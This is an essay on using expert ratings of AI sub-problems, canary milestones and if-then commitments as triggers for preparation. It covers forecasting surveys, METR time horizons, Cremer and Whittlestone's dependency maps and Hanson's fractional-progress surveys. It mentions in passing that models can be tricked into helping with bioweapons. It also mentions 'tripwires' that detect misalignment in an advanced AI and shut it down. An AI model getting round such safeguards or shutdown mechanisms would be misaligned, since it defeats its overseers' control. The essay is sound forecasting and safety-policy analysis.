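# Expert ratings of progress on the sub-problems of AI, and triggers for action built on them

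## What expert ratings and triggers are for

Expert ratings of AI progress are specialists' judgements of how far their field has got with a particular problem. To collect them, someone first divides a large AI capability, such as doing scientific research unaided, into sub-problems, which are the separate abilities or research problems that a system would have to master. Experts then rate each sub-problem on a stated scale. A trigger is a condition that an organisation writes down in advance, together with the action it will take once the condition is met. The condition can be that experts rate a certain sub-problem at a certain level. A funder might then release money, or an AI developer might put a safeguard in place.

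Planners want to know how long they have before a dangerous AI capability arrives, because preparation is often slow, and preparing for everything at once wastes money and slows useful work. In a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky gave the example of a model that could coach a novice through building a biological weapon. A developer could release such a model safely only if users had no way to trick it into helping, and could store it safely only if thieves could not copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Karnofsky described preventing such tricks as an open research problem that nobody could promise to solve by any given date. He also quoted the AI developer Anthropic on how much its security and safety teams had to hire to stand a reasonable chance of being ready.

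People usually answer the question of how close advanced AI is with a forecast date. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed such forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The survey he thought best asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2050, with a standard deviation of 110 years. Muehlhauser's own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years. He sometimes changed a colleague's mind about part of the reasoning behind a date, but the colleague rarely changed the date.

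Forecasts over shorter spans are narrower but unstable. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. If the revised date is right, a training programme timed to produce its first graduates in late 2029 would produce them more than a year late.

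Even a correct forecast of when an AI capability will arrive gives a planner nothing to watch in the meantime. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) criticized expert surveys because a spread of dates does not explain why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. They also criticized projects that track AI progress for following many indicators with little thought about which ones matter most. A list of rated sub-problems is meant to avoid both faults. Its items are close enough to present research for experts to judge, and each is chosen because it bears on the capability in question.

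Suppose a government wants two hundred inspectors able to audit AI systems that carry out AI research, and training them takes two years. It divides the ability to do AI research into writing research code, choosing which experiment to run, and judging whether a result is sound. Every six months it asks twenty experts to rate AI systems on each of these. It agrees in advance that the treasury will release the training money within sixty days once the median expert rates the choice of experiments at the level of a competent doctoral student. Nobody has to agree on the year in which that will happen. Karnofsky saw the same attraction in commitments by AI developers, because people who think a capability is imminent can expect safeguards soon, while people who think it is remote can expect little to be required beyond testing. Some of the disagreement will presumably move from the date to the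 wording of the condition, but the parties will then be arguing about something they can observe.

### Ratings, dates, scores and prices

Ratings are an alternative to three better-known kinds of evidence: forecast dates, benchmark scores and prediction-market prices. Automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of the people who build AI, is a good ability for comparing them because it was close enough in late 2026 to cause alarm. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

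Two forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can differ because the forecasters disagree about AI, or only because they have different events in mind. After METR's estimate appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They meant roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) set this forecast beside the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030 and the views of many sceptics.

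A benchmark score is a measurement on a fixed set of tasks. The one that matters most here is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced in 2025: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the procedure. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, let the model attempt the tasks, and fit a logistic curve for the model's chance of success. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

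$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. If $h$ is eight hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds at half of eight-hour tasks and at 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is two hours. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues gave estimates of four and four and a half months for the time in which the horizon doubles. That November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities of public models that bear on AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

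It is hard to judge from a time horizon how close AI is to automating research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who had been using time horizons to forecast automated coding, admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know what horizon would amount to it, or whether any finite one would. Tenfold increases in the horizon are also not equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons on test tasks also differ from those in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as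 OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A hypothetical prediction market contract pays one dollar if a leading developer hands all its research to AI before the end of 2027. If it trades at 40 cents, traders put the chance at around 40%. The market has an advantage over a survey because its price moves as news arrives and traders who are wrong lose money. But the price is still a forecast about a date, and a planner who sees it fall to 30 cents can't tell from the price which research problem turned out harder than traders had thought.

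A rating describes the current state of one sub-problem. METR's November update came close to producing one. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a routine part of its own research, and its staff judged none of the results useful. They were scoring individual pieces of work, not rating the whole field, but it would take little to go from one to the other. Together with the coding results, their verdict gives a picture of models that are strong at work a computer can check but still weak at a task that calls for research judgement. Neither a date nor a time horizon contains that information, which could help someone training inspectors.

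Ratings provide this detail, but they are opinions, and nobody can rerun them like a benchmark or settle them like a bet. Experts' ratings may also be inconsistent with their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) pointed out that surveys put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, yet researchers who judged their own subfields mostly thought that twenty years' work had covered only 5 or 10% of the distance, with little sign of acceleration. At that pace the rest would take centuries. Grace suspected, among other things, that the few people questioned worked in slow subfields or were hard to impress.

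### Warnings that come too early or too late

When experts attach probabilities to their judgements, readers can check their calibration by comparing those probabilities with how often the events happen. About one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance should occur. Checking this takes many forecasts, and it is easy to read too much into one. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the model that Lifland and his colleagues use gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold in November. They then read METR's report as implying a speed-up of that size, and concluded that something in the model was wrong. They may well be right, but events with a 4% chance do happen one time in twenty-five.

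In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval on those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66, wider than the span between her two percentiles, so she could hardly tell from the measurement how far off she was.

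A trigger can fail by firing too early or needlessly (a false alarm), or by firing too late or never (a miss). Which failure occurs depends heavily on lead time, the time an organisation needs to notice a signal, decide and finish the preparation. Suppose it takes two months to notice, three to decide and twelve to build a safeguard. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 19-fold over those seventeen months. A safeguard that has to be ready when models can handle a month of skilled work, about 170 hours, then needs a trigger set at roughly nine hours. By the central estimate, the model that surprised Cotra had already passed that level in March. The lead times here are invented and the trend may not hold, but the example shows how far ahead of the danger a trigger may have to be set.

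Cremer and Whittlestone would accept false alarms to avoid misses, because overspending a little on watching the wrong milestone does less harm than missing the approach of a large change. That seems right for monitoring, which is cheap, but less so for a trigger that halts a product or commits a large budget, where a few needless alarms could lose the whole scheme its support. They also concede that solving one milestone might bring very rapid progress on those that follow, in which case even a correct warning would leave no time to act. Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, which requires the safeguard once tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near.

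### From canaries to if-then commitments

Different people contributed the parts of this approach. In 2012 the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, began asking specialists what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfields had covered in twenty years. In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed four "canaries", achievements that would warn of human-level AI, named after the birds that warned miners of bad air. In 2021 Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a method for groups of experts to identify canaries, using the term for sub-problems on which many others depend. AI companies first adopted policies in the form of if-then commitments late in 2023, under which given safeguards will be in place if a model has a given capability. Karnofsky's primer described the general form in 2024, and a sequel from the Carnegie Endowment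 (2024) discussed which capabilities should count.

Karnofsky calls such a capability a tripwire, but the word has an older meaning. LessWrong's *Tripwire* entry defines it as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI, meaning aims at odds with its makers' intentions, and automatically shuts the system down. An entry on the EA Forum, another discussion site, traces this use to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists tripwires among the ways to restrict what an AI can do. Such a tripwire is an alarm built into the system that confines one particular AI. From here on, a tripwire capability means an ability dangerous enough that any model reaching it should have strong safeguards.

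In an interview later in 2020, Etzioni also spoke of "trip wires", but he meant signs that human-level AI was approaching. His article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, appeared in MIT Technology Review; *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints it in full with a critic's objections between the paragraphs. Etzioni wanted to replace speculation about superintelligence with something testable. He ruled out the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. He also ruled out victories at games such as Go, because human engineers had framed the problem and designed the solution. His own canaries, or warning signs, were a program that formulates its own learning problems, human-level driving, an AI doctor able to do most of a human doctor's job, and a limited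 Turing test, such as a substantive conversation with the voice assistant Alexa on a rich topic.

He concluded from the health of these canaries that worry was premature, and that when one did collapse there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. Hanson similarly expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, according to notes by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. The critic agreed that the canaries were good signs of human-level AI, but objected to them for that very reason. If a program that can do a doctor's job means that human-level AI is close, then its appearance is a poor time to begin work that may take many years. The critic compared the plan to funding disease control only after a local outbreak has started to spread. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, was somewhat more hopeful, on the grounds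 that anyone who deploys driverless cars and AI doctors will already have had to solve limited versions of the safety problem, though whether those solutions would extend to more general systems is a separate question.

In Stanford HAI's 2020 interview *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, Etzioni said that no canary had yet fallen, and that as long as none did, the danger might be decades or even centuries away. Six years later, the conversational canary has clearly fallen, since chatbots now hold long discussions of almost any subject. The self-directed learner is harder to judge, because AI is speeding up research at Anthropic but METR's staff find no use for the evaluations that models design. Etzioni had not described how good such a program must be or named anyone to judge it. He also had not attached an action to any of the four canaries, so nobody was committed to doing anything when the conversational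 one fell.

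## Dividing AI into sub-problems that can be rated

Etzioni chose his four canaries alone, but a government that makes progress on a list of sub-problems the trigger for training two hundred inspectors will have to explain why each item is on the list. A poorly chosen list also limits how useful the ratings can be. People have drawn up such lists in four main ways: by research subfield, by human ability, by concrete task, and by the limitations that experts see in current systems.

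### Four ways to draw up the list

Research subfields are the easiest starting point because the experts already belong to them. Hanson used them when he asked specialists about their own areas. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) divided AI research into 17 topics, and 475 people answered its survey. Experts could rate several of the topics, such as reasoning, agents and embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies), but the list also includes the role of academia, geopolitics and sustainability, which are not abilities that a system could have. AAAI set out to describe a field of research, so a planner can't use its list unchanged. Subfields also go out of date. Translation, summarising and question answering used to be separate specialities, and a single language model now does all three.

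Experts in a subfield also tend to favour particular methods. About 62% of respondents to AAAI's question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. An expert who believes this may give a language model's reasoning a lower rating because of how the model works, regardless of what it can do.

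A list of human abilities avoids that problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) names ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and deliberately ignores how a system achieves them. The OECD's list has nine abilities, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) has another ten. Burnell and colleagues thought it likely that some human faculties would turn out not to matter for AI, and that AI systems would have others that people lack. For instance, a human list has no entry for running as a thousand copies that share their results, though a planner might care more about that than about attention. Some faculties are also very broad. "Generation" covers speech, text, bodily movement and computer control, so a single rating would average a system's fluent writing with its clumsy control of robot hands.

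Concrete tasks are closer to what planners worry about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes tracking the share of AI research and engineering tasks that AI has largely automated, and how well models perform on cybersecurity and biosecurity tasks. Surveys that ask when AI will master each of a set of tasks divide the subject in the same way. People can fairly easily agree on whether a system has done a task, but it is harder to know what follows, since the system may have used a method that is no use elsewhere, which was Etzioni's complaint about Go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the relationship between benchmark results and real-world performance poorly understood. When models fail at a task, a task list doesn't show which ability they lack, so planners don't know what to watch for in the meantime.

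Asking experts what holds current systems back gives items that lie earlier on the path. But such a list depends on the methods in use at the time, and it leaves out obstacles nobody has run into yet. The fullest example comes from interviews by Carla Zoe Cremer, who later developed the canary method with Jess Whittlestone.

### What 25 experts thought was missing

Nearly all current AI is built on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. In 2019 and early 2020, Cremer interviewed 25 experts about its limitations. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two computational neuroscientists, two mathematicians and an engineer.

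She asked them what stood between deep learning and high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. She did not ask for dates. In conversations of 30 to 60 minutes she asked, for example, what deep learning would never be able to do, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. She fitted the questions to each person's expertise, so philosophers did not have to comment on adversarial attacks (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) or machine learning researchers on how children develop.

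The interviews produced 40 limitations. Some were narrow and technical, such as vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Many were gaps that a layman would recognise, in grammar, common sense, causal reasoning or object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight). One was conscious perception, for which there is no accepted test. Cremer kept the experts' own terms, even where two terms might have referred to the same problem. She wanted to collect the range of arguments and did not report how many people held each view, so the list doesn't show which limitations most experts took seriously.

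All 25 thought deep learning useful. They disagreed about how much more it needed. The optimists had seen performance rise with more data and computing power, and some expected reasoning and planning to emerge from more of the same. The pessimists thought that essential insights were missing, and often argued from what they knew of animal minds. Cremer traced the dispute to five open questions:

- whether neural networks form abstract concepts
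- whether their ability to generalise from training data is a reason for optimism
- whether they need causal models of the world, and can learn them
- whether planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough
- whether a system has to learn by intervening in a real environment

The experts also disagreed about what belonged on the list. When networks handled grammar badly, a pessimist concluded that an insight was missing, but an optimist might expect deep learning to solve the problem without one, or might think that intelligence didn't require the skill. If it doesn't, a low rating on that item is not evidence that the larger capability is far away.

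The sample was small, most of the interviewees worked in England or around San Francisco, and Cremer did all the interviewing and coding herself. Another interviewer in another place would probably have produced a somewhat different list, though these limitations don't make the 40 items wrong.

### From a list to a map

Forty items are too many to watch closely, and a list alone doesn't show which ones matter most. Cremer and Whittlestone use a three-step method to find the few that many others depend on.

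The organisers begin by choosing the event they are worried about and collecting milestones on the way to it. They interview a varied group of experts, then survey a larger group to see which milestones most people accept. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking anyone directly how to reach human-level AI, since nobody is an expert on that. But machine learning researchers do know where the methods they use every day fail, and the organisers can restate each failure as an ability that a system would need.

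The experts then draw arrows between the milestones. At a minimum, an arrow from A to B means that progress on A will allow further progress on B. The organisers can also require that A be necessary for B. Each expert may draw a map first and bring it to a moderated discussion, or the group may draw one together and vote where it can't agree.

Finally, the experts choose which milestones are canaries. A milestone qualifies if many arrows lead out of it, or if something important can't be reached without it. The people running the exercise decide how many arrows count as "many".

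Cremer and Whittlestone's first example was the use of AI to manipulate elections. They would start by asking people who run online influence campaigns which technical limits still hold them back. If voters leave when they notice they are talking to a bot, experts on language and machine learning would map the skills that a convincing bot needs. Sentiment analysis, the task of working out the attitude or feeling that a text expresses, might be the canary.

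For their second illustration, they restated the limitations from Cremer's interviews as 34 abilities, combined some of them, and drew a map of nearly thirty nodes for high-level machine intelligence. The two of them drew the map without a panel of experts and called it "far from definitive". They identified three candidate canaries from it.

One sub-problem was variable-binding representations. A system with these representations splits its input into parts and attaches symbols to them so that it can reuse them. It would recognize that "Anna taught Ben" and "Ben taught Anna" contain the same two roles, filled by different people. The map shows grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory as depending on this ability.

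Flexible memory was itself a candidate. It means storing knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve and revise when it learns something new. Cremer and Whittlestone gave a reason for each of its arrows. A system can't learn continuously unless it can find and modify what it learned before. When rewards come long after the actions that earned them, the system has to remember those actions. To draw an analogy, it has to retrieve an earlier case and compare it with the present one.

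The last candidate was positing unobservables, which means using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as the number of objects or a person's intentions. Cremer and Whittlestone thought this ability might depend on handling abstract concepts, and that reasoning about causes might in turn depend on positing unobservables.

### Did progress follow the map?

Cremer's interviews ended a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessors, in mid-2020. Since then grammar and reading comprehension have stopped being serious limitations, and models can answer questions about images and prove new theorems. If the map was right, variable binding should have come before grammar and mathematics. Perhaps it did, but no researcher announced that variable binding was solved before the other skills appeared. The skills arrived more or less together as developers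 trained larger models on more data, and researchers still argue about what kind of representations those models contain. If specialists can detect a canary only by looking inside a network afterwards, it gives little warning.

The map is less accurate about flexible memory. It treats flexible memory as a prerequisite for analogical reasoning, yet language models became competent at analogies while their weights stayed fixed after training, so a model in use learned nothing lasting from its conversations. Developers worked around this by letting models read more text at once and keep notes in files. A defender of the map could call that flexible memory, but only by stretching the definition after the fact. Continual learning, which the map puts later, still seems to lag, as Cremer and Whittlestone would have predicted. This is hard to confirm because Burnell and colleagues found in March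 2026 that the available tests for learning still had large gaps. As for positing unobservables, models learned to talk about intentions and causes from the same training, with neither visibly coming first.

AI advanced unevenly. In 2025 *A Definition of AGI* reported that systems with impressive benchmark results could solve only about half of a set of human cognitive tests, many of which look simple to people. We would expect uneven progress if the abilities are partly separate, but it doesn't show which of them had to come first. The public record may not allow a stricter check. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from dated events, but found that the way capabilities had progressed could not be inferred from the record without strong extra assumptions.

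The order on the map looks mostly wrong, or at least of little use as a warning. One likely reason is that Cremer and Whittlestone's three candidate canaries are all abilities that a trained system might have, rather than ways of training one. When they argued that canaries exist, they cited multi-layered learning and stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network by many small corrections, as past advances that had unlocked many others. Both are ways of training a system. What unlocked so much after 2020 was also a way of training, on a larger scale, as the optimists among Cremer's interviewees had said it might be.

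### A canary with a way round it

A carefully drawn map of sub-problems can still fail if it leaves out one arrow. Suppose the government that needs inspectors asks what AI must master before it can carry out research projects unaided. Its experts name five sub-problems and draw a map in which each arrow means that one item must be solved before another. The table lists the arrows, and the last column counts how many other items cannot be solved until the item in that row is.

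| Item | Depends on | Others it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping usable records of past work | nothing | 4 |
| Running thousands of cheap experiments | nothing | 1 |
| Learning from failed experiments | records | 3 |
| Choosing the next experiment | learning from failures | 1 |
| Planning a long project | learning from failures | 1 |
| Doing research unaided | choosing, planning, cheap experiments | 0 |

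Record-keeping blocks more sub-problems than any other. Without it, a system can't learn from failures, and so can't choose experiments or plan, both of which it needs to do research unaided. Learning from failures has more direct arrows leading out of it (two, against one for record-keeping), but it comes a step later. If each step takes a year, the experts will see record-keeping solved three years before unaided research arrives, and learning from failures only two years before. The government needs two years to train its inspectors and up to sixty days to release the money, so only record-keeping would be solved early enough to serve as the trigger.

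Now suppose that a system able to run thousands of cheap experiments doesn't need good records, because it can repeat any experiment whose result it has lost. This adds an arrow from cheap experiments to learning from failures, and either of the two arrows into learning is now enough. Developers may then solve cheap experiments first and automate research completely without solving record-keeping. The experts would still rate record-keeping as unsolved, so the trigger would never fire, which is a miss even though all their ratings were correct.

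Once the government knows about the second route, it can monitor learning from failures instead, which still blocks three items. This gives a year less warning and could leave the inspectors up to two months late. Alternatively, it can set the trigger to fire when either record-keeping or cheap experiments is solved, which keeps the three years of warning but causes more false alarms. Learning that the route exists is the hard part. Longer inputs and note files may have been a similar route around flexible memory, and the 2021 map did not show it.

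### Objections to mapping

Cremer and Whittlestone themselves raised a main objection to their method, that a wrong map could direct attention and money to the wrong research. They replied that the realistic alternative is ad hoc guesses by individual scholars, which they expected to be wrong more often than the judgement of a well-organised group. They also noted that researchers already rely on private maps of this sort when they choose projects. To limit the damage, they would mark the uncertain parts of the map and set a low bar for calling something a canary. That is a fair answer to someone who would rather have no map, but their comparison with individual guesses is a conjecture. They more or less admitted this when they wrote that only trials could show how accurate the method is. No group of experts drew their own map, so it hardly counts as a trial, and its poor performance in hindsight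 is only weak evidence against the method.

A map showing which problems, once solved, would allow progress on others can also guide researchers in choosing what to work on next. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that the exercise might speed up AI research and asked users to be careful, but they expected the benefits of informing the public to outweigh the harms. The worry is plausible, because Cremer had offered her five open questions as the basis of a research agenda for overcoming the limitations. The effect is probably small today, because a leading developer knows its own bottlenecks better than a visiting panel does. Organisers who are still worried could publish the ratings and keep the links between problems private, though outsiders could not then check those links.

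Because a solved canary might leave too little time to act, the two suggested that later maps should include estimates of how long each step takes. An organiser could then add up the times along the quickest route from each candidate to the dangerous capability, and drop any candidate whose total is shorter than the lead time. This would help, but the estimates would be as unstable as other forecasts about AI. They would be least reliable when AI is speeding up AI research, because past steps would then be a poor guide to how long the next ones take.

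### Tests of a good list

A list has good coverage if a system that solved every item would have the capability in question. To test this, organisers can ask people who did not help to write the list to imagine a system that gets full marks on every item and still fails at the job. Any reason they give for the failure is a candidate for the list. Burnell and colleagues noticed that their own ten faculties do not include speed, although a self-driving car has to recognise hazards quickly as well as correctly.

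The items should overlap as little as possible, because if two of them name the same problem, one advance will look like two. Cremer and Whittlestone suspected that representation and variable binding were the same problem, and that analogical reasoning was the same as the ability to carry learning from one domain to another. To check for overlap, organisers can write the items on cards, ask several experts to sort them into piles separately, and ask why they sorted them that way. If the experts always put two cards in the same pile, those items may need to be merged. Some overlap will remain, because human faculties build on one another and machine faculties presumably do too.

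The organisers should know which items depend on which, or mark the dependency as unknown. For each arrow, they need to record whether it means "helps" or "must come first", who proposed it, and any ways around it that the experts could think of. Where the experts can't say whether one item depends on another, watching both is safer. Cremer and Whittlestone expected poorly understood milestones to split into several as research went on, so the organisers will also need to redraw the arrows from time to time.

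An expert also has to be able to judge each item. Experts can't judge conscious perception, and reasoning is harder to judge than it looks. When AAAI asked what a process must have to count as reasoning, 57% of those who answered chose several steps leading to a conclusion and 37% chose a guarantee that the results are correct. Two respondents could watch the same system do the same work and rate it very differently. "Chooses the next experiment as well as a competent doctoral student" is a better item, because an expert can judge a set of choices without knowing who made them. A simple way to check an item is to have two experts rate the same system on it separately, then ask each what the system would have to do to earn a higher rating. If neither can name anything, the item needs rewriting before anyone builds a trigger on it.

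## Asking what fraction of the distance has been covered

The simplest scale for rating progress on a sub-problem is the fraction of distance. An expert estimates what percentage of the way from a past starting point to human-level performance the field has covered. Hanson used this scale in the survey he began after a 2012 conference on probability in AI, a subject he had worked on twenty years before. His own guess for the areas he knew best was 5 to 10%, and a few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Until 2017 he also asked researchers he met at talks and workshops how far their subfield had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human-level abilities.

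He wanted people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise an expert could define the field in hindsight to include only what had gone well, and report great progress.

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked machine learning researchers a more exact version of the question, which AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* reproduces. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said how many years they had spent in it. They then considered three levels of progress: A, the state of the area when they joined it; B, its state now; and C, the point at which software would have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". The survey asked what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered. It also asked whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of the respondent's time in the area,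 or about the same in both.

### From a fraction to a number of years

If a subfield covered a fraction $f$ of the distance in $T$ years, its average pace was $f/T$ per year. The remaining distance is $1-f$, so at the same pace the rest will take

$$t = \frac{1-f}{f/T} = T\left(\frac{1}{f}-1\right)$$

With $T = 20$ and $f = 5\%$, this gives $20 \times 19 = 380$ years. The table applies the formula to some answers from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

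| Subfield | Expert and year | Covered in 20 years | Years left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | 180 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | already past human level | none |

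Small differences in a low rating change the result greatly. An expert who says 5% instead of 10% adds 200 years to the estimate, and probably no one can tell 5% from 10% by reflecting on a career.

The two rows on constraints are also odd. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that obey a set of rules, as when a school draws up a timetable, and constraint reasoning is largely the same research. Yet Faltings thought the field had passed human level before the twenty years began, while Rossi thought it had come a tenth of the way and was slowing down. The question didn't specify what to judge, so he may have been thinking of how fast a program solves a well-defined puzzle, while she may have been thinking of how people cope with vague or conflicting demands.

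### What the two surveys found

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the simple formula to both surveys and counted the years from 2020. The answers from the roughly 15 people Hanson asked gave a median of 372 years, the result for an answer of 5% in 2012, minus the eight years to 2020. The 2016 survey gave a median of 36 years, based on 107 of 111 answers. AI Impacts left out answers of 100% or more because it was interested in subfields that still had progress to make.

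Two surveys with nearly the same question produced answers that differ tenfold. Part of the difference may come from the choice of subfields. The 2016 survey went only to machine learning researchers, while Hanson's respondents included specialists in knowledge representation and analogical reasoning, which nobody in the 2016 survey named as their area. Answers within the 2016 survey also differed widely by experience. The median was 24 years among the 69 respondents with less than ten years in their area, 86 years among the 38 with at least ten, and 142 years among the eight with at least twenty.

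If progress had been steady, as the formula assumes, newcomers and veterans who judged it correctly would have reached the same estimate. Take a field that has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years at a constant pace. A researcher who joined five years ago has seen it cover about 1.3% of the distance that remained when they joined. The formula gives 380 years for both 1.3% in five years and 5% in twenty. In the survey, newcomers and veterans got different results, so either the pace had changed or the two groups were measuring progress differently.

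The answers also varied with the breadth of the area. Respondents who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole gave a median of 32 years, against 44 for those who named a narrower subfield such as robotics. AI Impacts pointed out that the broad estimates should be at least as long as the narrow ones if human-level machine learning implies human-level performance in each of its parts. The twelve-year gap is modest, and the counts of broad and narrow answers (69 and 70) add up to more than the 107 used, so it deserves less weight than the gap between newcomers and veterans.

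On the companion question, 67% of the 2016 respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. The published paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gives 65%. Of the nine people whose views on acceleration Hanson recorded, four saw progress speeding up, three saw a constant pace and two saw it slowing.

The survey's organisers included the fraction question as an indirect check on forecast dates, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The median date that respondents gave directly was also 36 years from 2020, which seemed to confirm the forecasts, but it was decades later when the survey asked about occupations instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes such wording effects as significant in expert surveys generally. The organisers tried two forms of each date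 question but only one form of the fraction question, so they could not tell how much wording affected its answers.

### Did later surveys repeat the question?

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeats the fraction question word for word, but AI Impacts' results page does not report the answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones and also gives no fractions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) does report answers to the companion question from 2023. Most respondents had seen faster progress in the second half of their time in the area, although their median time there was only five years.

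A further round took place in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, written in 2025, still listed its results as "coming soon". The fractions from 2016 therefore remain the latest that AI Impacts has analysed, although its published data for 2022 may allow someone else to do the calculation. That would be worth doing, because respondents in 2022 answered just before ChatGPT appeared, and their fractions would show whether researchers thought the distance was shrinking faster than in 2016.

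### What steady growth does to the result

Most respondents in 2016 thought progress was speeding up, which the simple formula ignores. Suppose instead that the pace grows at a constant rate $g$, so that after $s$ years it is $e^{gs}$ times the starting pace. Adding up the progress made over those years gives a distance proportional to $e^{gs}-1$. If the whole journey takes $T+t$ years, the fraction covered in the first $T$ is

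$$f = \frac{e^{gT}-1}{e^{g(T+t)}-1}$$

and solving for the remaining time gives

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{e^{gT}-1}{f}\right)-T$$

If the pace doubles every six years, $g = \ln 2/6$, or about 0.116 per year. The pace then grows about tenfold over twenty years, and a rating of 5% for that period implies about 25 years remaining, instead of the 380 given by the simple formula. As $g$ approaches zero, the two results converge. The next table gives the years remaining for several ratings, each covering twenty years.

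| Fraction covered | Constant pace | Pace doubles every 12 years | Pace doubles every 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 73 | 39 |
| 5% | 380 | 46 | 25 |
| 10% | 180 | 34 | 19 |
| 20% | 80 | 23 | 13 |

At a constant pace, an expert who says 1% of the distance has been covered implies a wait about 25 times as long as one who says 20%. If the pace doubles every six years, the wait is only three times as long. The assumed growth rate then matters more than the rating, but neither survey measured that rate; respondents said whether progress had sped up, but not by how much.

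If the questionnaire also asked experts how many times as much progress the second half of the period had brought as the first, organisers could calculate the growth rate from the answer. With $k$ as that ratio, the rate is $g = 2\ln k/T$. A pace that doubles every six years brings about 3.2 times as much progress in the second of two decades as in the first. Most of Hanson's early respondents said they had noticed no acceleration, and they would surely have noticed that much. So they can't have meant 25 years by 5%, though the same rating would imply 25 years if the pace had been growing without their noticing it.

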